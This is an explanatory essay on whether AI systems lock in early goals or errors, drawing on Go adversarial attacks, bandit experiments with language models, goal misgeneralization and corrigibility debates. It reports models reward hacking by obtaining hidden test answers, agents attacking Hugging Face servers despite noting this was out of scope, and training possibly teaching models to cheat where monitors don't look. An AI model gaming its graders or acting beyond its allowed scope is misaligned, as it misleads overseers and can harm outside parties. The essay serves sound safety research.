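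Evolution is slow even when each step helps. By the formulas Yudkowsky uses, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, and needs about 875 generations to do so among 500,000 individuals. If a wheel needs three parts that are useless separately, evolution can't favor any of them until all three appear together by chance. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given animal, about one animal in a trillion will have all three. An engineer can imagine the complete wheel, notice that a design lacks an axle, and add one.

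Many of the traps in earlier sections affect only searches that work like evolution. The robot programs that crowded into a dead end 1 meter from the exit failed because the search compared distances without factoring in the wall. A program able to account for walls would have gone the other way.

But Yudkowsky expects early AIs to fall between evolution and human engineers, and only sufficiently advanced ones to go beyond us. In broolucks' argument, the system closes off regions early, while it still searches partly blindly. An engineer who had discarded the idea of rotation would never notice the missing axle, so the system's later reasoning would have to reopen those regions. Arbital requires this of an efficient agent, which must be able to conceive of any useful strategy that humans can.

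An AI might also learn from others. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about rapid self-improvement in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view as roughly that no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of total progress. If so, an AI stuck on an early idea would see competitors succeed with other ideas, and could copy them without exploring them itself. But if one AI pulls far ahead, as Yudkowsky thinks possible, it loses this source of correction and has to rely on its own reasoning.

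### Which errors self-improvement filters out

One commenter in the 2013 thread dismissed broolucks' examples of algorithms that get stuck early, arguing that systems with such crippling errors never get as far as improving themselves.

This reply works well for errors that slow the system down. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 systems have an error that lowers their chance of completing each round of self-improvement from 90 to 60 percent. After ten rounds, about 349 systems without the error and 6 with it remain, so fewer than 2 percent of the remaining systems have the error.

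If the error hides a better option but doesn't slow any of the ten rounds, half of the survivors still have it. For example, an AI could misjudge a branch of mathematics that it never needs and still improve as fast as its rivals. The filter also can't remove an error that every system shares, even one that slows improvement, because there is no system without the error to outlast the others.

### How far a small share of exploration reaches

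Computer scientists have methods for the kind of continued exploration that another commenter expected of a long-lived agent, such as the upper confidence bound (UCB). Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, use a simple version that gives each option the score

average reward so far + √(1/n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option. The agent always picks the highest score. An option that has averaged 0.6 over 16 tries scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. An option that paid 0.2 on its only try scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the agent gives it another chance. An untried option has an infinite score, so the agent tries everything at least once.

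An agent can try every option when there are ten, but not when there are 2^1000. If it uses 1 percent of a million steps for exploration, it has 10,000 tries. That is enough to visit each of 1,000 regions ten times, but if there are a million regions, it will miss at least 99 percent of them. It therefore has to guess which uncertain regions to try, and it will skip any that it is wrongly sure about. So the commenter's reply is strongest for an agent that can also reason about regions it hasn't visited, as the climber did about the river.

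### Go programs that amateurs can beat

In the board game Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs are far stronger than any human, yet they make an error that humans can see. In the "cyclic attack", the attacker lets the program form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. The program treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

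*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers found the attack by training a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. This second program loses to human amateurs, but it beat the 2022 version of KataGo in 97 percent of games. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

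Both of Yudkowsky's conditions seem to hold here. The mistake is obvious to a human who knows what to look for, and it is a mistake by KataGo's own standard, since KataGo trains to win. It lasted long after KataGo had become better than humans at Go.

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that KataGo is not smarter than us in the sense he meant. It can't read about the attack or work out why it lost, whereas a human beginner can learn the defense from a short explanation. The example counts against the idea that superhuman performance alone makes a system efficient, but we can learn little from it about an AI that understands explanations better than we do.

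People learned of the error from a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. Without that program, the error with the ring might still be unknown, and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't cover errors that no one knows about.

### How far retraining fixed the error

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested whether retraining could remove the weakness. They examined three defenses and trained new attackers against each one. The table gives the attackers' win rates. A "visit" is one step of the program's search before a move, and KataGo is superhuman with as few as 64 visits.

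| Defended program | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | A new kind, without a ring | 91% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | Ring | 81% |
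| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| A program with a different type of network | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

KataGo's developer retrained the program by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8 percent as much computing power as the defense, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent using a slightly different ring.

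The second defense was to alternate between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each version of KataGo could usually beat the attackers it had already faced. It still lost to new attackers, although humans find all these rings about equally easy to handle.

The third defense tested whether the error came from using convolutional networks. Go programs normally use these networks, which evaluate the board by building up from local patterns, and a ring is hard to recognize locally. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from its own games, so it could not have copied the error from another program. It still had the same weakness, and lost 2.5 percent of its games even to the original attacker,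 which had never trained against it.

They suggest that self-play may be the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may explore too little and settle into a local equilibrium, where its way of judging groups succeeds against every opponent it meets. This resembles broolucks' trap, but they didn't test the explanation, and they note that the cause could instead lie in deep learning more generally.

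The error was not locked in, because retraining corrected the program's response to each attack it had met. Over the nine rounds, discovering what was wrong by finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. According to Tseng and colleagues, these programs fail to represent the ring at all, so they don't support the suggestion that a system may know it is stuck and not care.

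### Deciding whether to think again

Even an agent that is able to find an error must decide whether looking for it is worth the effort. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated this as a decision like any other in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about. They gave each possible piece of thinking a value:

value of thinking = expected value of the choice after thinking − value of the choice the agent would make now − cost of the time

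The agent has to estimate the first two quantities, and it may do so using the estimates that need checking.

Suppose the climber on her 900-meter hill could spend an hour looking across the river with a telescope. If she saw a 3,000-meter mountain, she would gain 2,100 meters, ignoring the effort of crossing. If she thinks the probability of seeing one is r, she values looking at 2,100r meters minus whatever the hour is worth to her. The mountain is in fact there, so looking would gain her almost 2,100 meters.

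| Her probability r that the mountain is there | Estimated value if looking costs 10 | Estimated value if looking costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 104.99 |
| 0.1% | −7.9 | 2.09 |
| 1 in a million | −9.998 | −0.008 |

At 0.1 percent, she won't spend an hour on the telescope, so she never checks her low estimate because it is low. But she would look if she could do it 1,000 times faster. This supports Yudkowsky, because a more intelligent agent can think faster and so check many things that seem unlikely. Extra speed helps less the more confident she is, and at a probability of zero she wouldn't check however little time it took.

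She could also test how reliable her map is. If she rechecks 100 squares with low figures and finds 2 badly wrong, she might raise r to 2 percent, and looking would be worth 32 even at the higher cost. The test works only if the squares she checks are like the ones she hasn't visited. If all the bad figures are across the river, rechecking her own side will make her trust the map more.

She can also go wrong if she judges each piece of thinking as though it were her last before acting, a simplification Russell and Wefald used to make the calculation practical. Suppose the telescope is useless until she cleans it. Cleaning it shows her nothing, and neither does looking through a dirty lens, so both steps seem worthless unless she considers them together.

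KataGo's search has the weakness we would expect from Russell and Wefald's formula. Its network guides which moves to examine and evaluates the positions they lead to, so extra search often relies on the same mistaken evaluation. Extra search helped against one attacker tested by Tseng and colleagues, whose win rate fell from 81 percent when KataGo used 512 visits per move to 4 percent at 4,096. But the attacker in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* could beat the original KataGo even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

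### Errors that aren't worth correcting

An agent that has found a better option may still have a good reason to keep its current one. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. They were arguing about whether markets get stuck with inferior technologies, but the distinction also applies to such an agent.

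| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | History determined the outcome, but nothing was lost | She climbed one of two equally high hills |
| Second | A sensible choice turned out to be inferior | She learns of the higher mountain only after settling on her hill, and crossing now costs more than it would gain |
| Third | A better option was known and worth its cost, but the agent didn't take it | She knows about the mountain, could cross cheaply, and stays |

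Only the last row describes a mistake we could have expected the agent to avoid. If the mountain is worth 2,100 more than the hill but the climber would lose 2,500 by crossing, an intelligent climber stays. If she would lose 500, she should cross.

An AI might know that it is stuck with a worse design and correctly decide that switching isn't worth it. Suppose a self-improving AI has built its software on an early data format. A better format would gain it 1 unit of value a day for the next 1,000 days, but it would have to rewrite every module, losing 2 units on each. It should switch if it has 100 modules but keep the old format if it has 600. With 600 modules, a wiser AI would make the same choice unless it also found a more efficient way to rewrite them. An error can therefore become permanent because the agent noticed it too late, even if the agent has no bias.

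Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that known and fixable errors last long in markets, since anyone who can fix one can profit from it. Arbital gives a counterexample. A company's share price often rises right after it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. The mistake continued because those investors didn't make the decision and couldn't profit by correcting it themselves. An AI with several parts could have the same problem, as in the tug-of-war broolucks imagined between a rational center and everything else.

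### Models that state the right choice and make another

Language models offer a small but direct example of this kind of divided system. Schmied and colleagues gave Google's Gemma2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) a set of colored buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and let them press 50 times. A sensible player would try all the buttons and then mostly press the best.

The models stopped exploring too soon. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried an average of 40 percent of them and the two larger ones 65 percent. With 20 buttons, the largest model tried 45 percent. The models did most of this exploration in the first ten presses, then kept returning to whichever button had given the highest reward so far. When they had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, models of all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons.

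Schmied and colleagues then tested whether the largest model could work out which button to press. They asked it to write out the UCB method, calculate each button's score and act on the result. It correctly identified the button with the highest score in 87 percent of cases. But when its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 percent of the time (the figure is 64 percent in the paper's introduction).

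These two choices can differ only while some button remains untried, because an untried button has an infinite score. So the model had usually calculated that it should try a new button, but then pressed one it had already tried.

This is the closest match to broolucks' tug-of-war in either body of evidence. One part of the process notices the error, checks it and gets the right answer, but another part keeps doing what has worked before. The commenter's proof assumed that a system corrects any bias it knows of, but this system can calculate the right correction without making it.

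The model may still have cared about reward, though. In another test, Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once at the start. This improved performance more than any other change they tested, and the largest model did almost as well as the UCB method. A model with some other aim would have had little reason to use the extra information so well. A better explanation seems to be that the models were drawn to buttons that had already given a reward. The researchers found that the models gave these buttons far too high a probability.

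Some of the greedy choices may also have been reasonable. In the test with 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward over 50 presses than the UCB method did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run. With so few presses, trying every button can lose more reward than it gains. But this doesn't justify the gap between calculation and choice, because in that test the model was instructed to follow its calculation.

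The tendency to explore too little could also be corrected. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models further with rewards from the game. After 10,000 updates, the smallest model tried fewer buttons than before, but by 30,000 it tried more. An extra reward for each untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 percent. Models that learned from examples of the UCB method did about as well as the method itself. But in each case, people had recognized the problem and chosen the remedy. A self-improving AI would have to do both itself, and it might rate the remedy poorly if it checked its progress after only 10,000 updates.

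The largest model was much less likely than the smallest to repeat an action just because it was frequent, but it was still greedy. When Schmied and colleagues filled the record with repeated presses of a single button, the smallest model chose that button 96 percent of the time, even if its reward was low. The largest did so only 14 percent of the time. The researchers expect their findings to hold for even larger models but didn't test any. Gemma2 dates from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are much more capable, so they may be far less likely to calculate that they should explore and then not do it. Researchers could test this by repeating the button experiment with a longer run and counting how often it happens.

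## Whether being stuck would make an AI safe

In the 2013 thread, broolucks welcomed lock-in, arguing that an AI that had settled early on "do what humans want" would never reach for its reward button, however intelligent it became. Another LessWrong commenter described their dog whining for food it couldn't get out of a cupboard, and expected early AIs to fail in similarly harmless ways. The commenter thought it would be good for a learner to get stuck where it never explores annoying approaches.

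The dog leaves the cupboard closed because it can't open it, and a cleverer dog would get the food. The AI broolucks described could press the button but doesn't want to, and only this kind of restraint could last as the AI became more intelligent.

The case for safety is that a training procedure that works as intended at first has built the right derived goal, Z, and that nothing can displace Z once it is in control. If so, the AI will go on behaving well and leave its reward alone. This was a guess by broolucks, who said that such procedures were "probably" safe and that Z might turn out to be surprising.

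### What good early behavior can show

Yudkowsky's warning about weak AIs counts against the first claim, because an AI whose only goal is to have its button pressed may behave well until it is strong enough to take control of the button.

Good behavior can also mislead even when the AI isn't waiting for a chance to misbehave. If two goals lead to the same actions in every situation that comes up in training, even a million perfect runs would not show which goal the AI has.

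*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this situation in simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

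In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward never distinguished color from shape, so neither choice was a mistake by that standard. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

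A system's own value estimates may not show designers what Z is, because the system may not act on them. The CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for getting the coin, had one component that estimated future reward and another that chose moves. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there.

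Small changes to training can prevent these failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it elsewhere. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to follow it anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. Designers also have to think of the ambiguity before they can remove it through training, which is easy when the possible goals are a coin and a wall, but much harder when they are "do what humans want" and "do what humans approve of".

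These experiments are evidence against inferring the right Z from good early behavior, but they don't show that a wrong Z would be permanent. Langosco and colleagues mostly tested agents after their training had ended, and more training with moved coins would probably have corrected them. *CoinRun* (2023) even describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without receiving any reward information there.

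Language models can also have aims that their instructions don't mention. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in small grid worlds. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to reach its goal, but a key that served no purpose also influenced its movements. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The extra aim did little harm here, since the agent still reached its goal in about 99 percent of runs.

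Finally, a system may leave something alone because it misunderstands the situation, like the dog with the cupboard. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that some apparently safe behavior in leading models comes from such misunderstandings. We should expect this behavior to disappear as models improve, so it is poor evidence of a safe Z.

### Whether trained systems leave their scoring alone

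If broolucks was right, an AI's early idea of its reward should keep it from tampering with that reward. For a current model, the closest thing to a reward button is the test or grader that scores its work. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depends mainly on how one scores the cheating.

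| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given, beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating included obtaining hidden information about the tests and the expected answers. The wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating may not all come from the model's own aims.

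Other models have the same habit. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. They may instead have been doing what any resourceful problem solver does when stuck, but there is separate evidence that training matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks.

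These results support one part of broolucks' argument and weaken another. A model that cheats on METR's tests receives no reward for it, since its training is over. So it seems to be pursuing a derived goal it picked up during training, but this goal doesn't stop it from manipulating its score. Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal is compatible with this, because the computations that training strengthens may be about the grader.

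A better test of broolucks' claim would give a model a rule against cheating and then see whether the rule survives training that rewards cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained copies of it to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then trained these copies and the original on programming tasks that rewarded cheating.

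The original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on one set of problems that a model can solve only by cheating. The copies with the rule also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution. Some effects of the earlier training survived, but not all of them were reassuring. On unrelated writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful", the copies still cheated less than the original. But on the programming problems, monitoring systems caught a smaller share of the copies' cheating than of the original's.

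The copies may never have firmly learned the rule for programming. Before the training that rewarded cheating, they already cheated about as often as the original on another set of programming problems. Larger models might also retain a rule better. Still, Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards of this kind may have contributed to recent incidents with much more capable systems. In one, OpenAI agents noted in their reasoning that attacking the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was out of scope. The filter broolucks imagined would have stopped them at that point, but they went ahead with the attack.

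broolucks could reply that none of these models controlled its own training, so none could protect Z. A self-improving AI that chose its own changes might refuse training that rewarded cheating, as the realistic agent refuses to rewrite its goal. That is fair, but the AI would then lock in the goal it has when it gains control of its training, after many rounds of reward from imperfect graders, and not necessarily the one it settled on first. Good behavior at the beginning would tell us even less about the goal the AI ends up keeping.

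### When an early goal survives later training

Early goals sometimes survive, and their survival doesn't depend on whether they are good. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the networks to find a different object. Finally, they tested which object each network would go to when given a choice of two, using various pairs.

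The networks had fairly consistent preferences, rather than behaving erratically or pursuing the last object they had learned to find. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of a network's choices. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often. Preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for colors and shapes that were no longer related to the reward.

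The first goal could also keep the second from forming. Suppose a network learns to find red crosses and then black crosses. It already heads for crosses, so it gets the reward without learning much about black. Brown and Young found that when two goals share a feature, the network values the shared feature more and the new feature less than it otherwise would. Training on the same two objects in the reverse order can therefore change the network's final preferences considerably.

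Suppose an AI first learns to be honest and then trains with a grader that usually rewards honesty. Its honesty already earns most of the reward, which may protect it from learning much about pleasing the grader. But if it learns to please graders first, later training in honesty may have just as little effect, because pleasing the grader earns that reward too. In both cases the later training looks successful. This extrapolates from small networks in mazes, and large models may behave differently.

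There is some evidence that early influences persist in language models too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models that were given different material about AI while learning to predict text. All of them then went through the same further training, which included more than two million conversations, some about safety. Afterwards, the models given positive accounts of AI still behaved better than the baseline models. Whoever chooses the early material can use this effect for good, but a harmful influence might also survive further training.

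### A goal that accepts correction

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different way to make the early stages matter less. In his 2017 post *Corrigibility*, he describes a corrigible AI as one that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix its mistakes and stay in control of it. He claims that such an AI will tend to become more corrigible and better behaved over time, even if it starts with a somewhat inaccurate idea of what people want.

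Omohundro expected agents to guard their goals, and an agent that does so will pass on any distortion in them to its successors. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may not know exactly what those are, but it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better. Suppose two corrigible AIs start with errors of 40 and 10, on some scale, in their estimates of those preferences, and each new version halves the error. After ten versions, the errors are about 0.04 and 0.01. If each version instead copied its predecessor's goal exactly, the errors would still be 40 and 10.

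Christiano calls the set of starting points that lead to acceptable results a broad "basin of attraction", a mathematical term for a region from which everything flows to the same place, as rain anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. In his view, designers only have to start the AI somewhere in the right basin, whereas broolucks thinks they have to put it on the right mountain, because it stays on the first one it finds.

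Yudkowsky objected that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than humans, then behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle it had been following. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it examines and might reinterpret. He also argued that it is fairly easy to predict whether people would object to being misled, and that an AI should get better at this as it gets smarter. But he granted that corrigibility learned from training can fail in unfamiliar situations and is not adequate protection by itself.

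Another objection is that an AI could drift out of the valley without meaning to. One LessWrong commenter imagines an AI that wants whatever its supervisor wants. It learns how much she loves her best friend, begins to care about the friend too, and decides to obey her unless she tries to hurt him. The exception is small, but the AI is no longer fully corrigible and now has a reason to protect the exception. If each new version had a 1 percent chance of a lasting change like this, about 37 percent of such AIs would still be fully corrigible after 100 versions.

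In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen argues that AI developers will run out of visible errors to correct. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. The shipbuilders will soon fix every leak they can see, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and to prepare for that they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. An AI that has spent years doing research, improving itself and thinking about its own aims will likewise differ from the AI its developers tested, and nobody has a good theory of how. Even an honest AI may be unable to warn its developers, because it doesn't yet know what it will conclude.

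Training can also hide a problem without removing it. If developers penalize every case of cheating they find, the model may stop cheating or may learn to cheat where they don't look. METR found the open misbehavior of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

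A commenter asked Gillen why an AI couldn't notice such changes as they began and report them. People who lose their religion, for example, often do so in stages, with doubts that a pastor could respond to. Gillen agreed that some changes would be gradual enough to catch, but expected many to happen quickly once the AI turned its attention to them. He considers this approach almost certain to fail, though he admits that his estimate is rough and hard to make without bias. Whether the approach could work depends largely on how suddenly an AI's aims can change when it examines them, and no experiments have tested this on systems as capable as the ones he has in mind.

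### When a fixed goal is the better bet

Whether lock-in makes an AI safer depends on how likely the early goal is to be right and on how later correction would affect it. For example, correction might repair half of all wrong goals but spoil 5 percent of right ones, because the people or graders who correct the goals also make mistakes.

| Chance that the early goal is right | Chance of a right goal in the end if the goal is fixed | Chance if people can correct it |
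|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 94.6% |

With these invented figures, lock-in is the better choice only if the early goal has more than about a 91 percent chance of being right. The CoinRun agent shows how hard it is to justify that much confidence from good behavior in training. But if Gillen is right and correction repairs only 5 percent of wrong goals, lock-in is better whenever the early goal has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. It would be better only because correction does so little. If the early goal had a 60 percent chance of being right, lock-in would still leave a wrong goal in place 40 percent of the time.

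Developers who keep an AI correctable can still lock in its goal later, when they know more about it, but they can't reverse that decision once they've made it. This favors waiting, as long as the AI doesn't gain enough control over its own training to lock in a goal itself.
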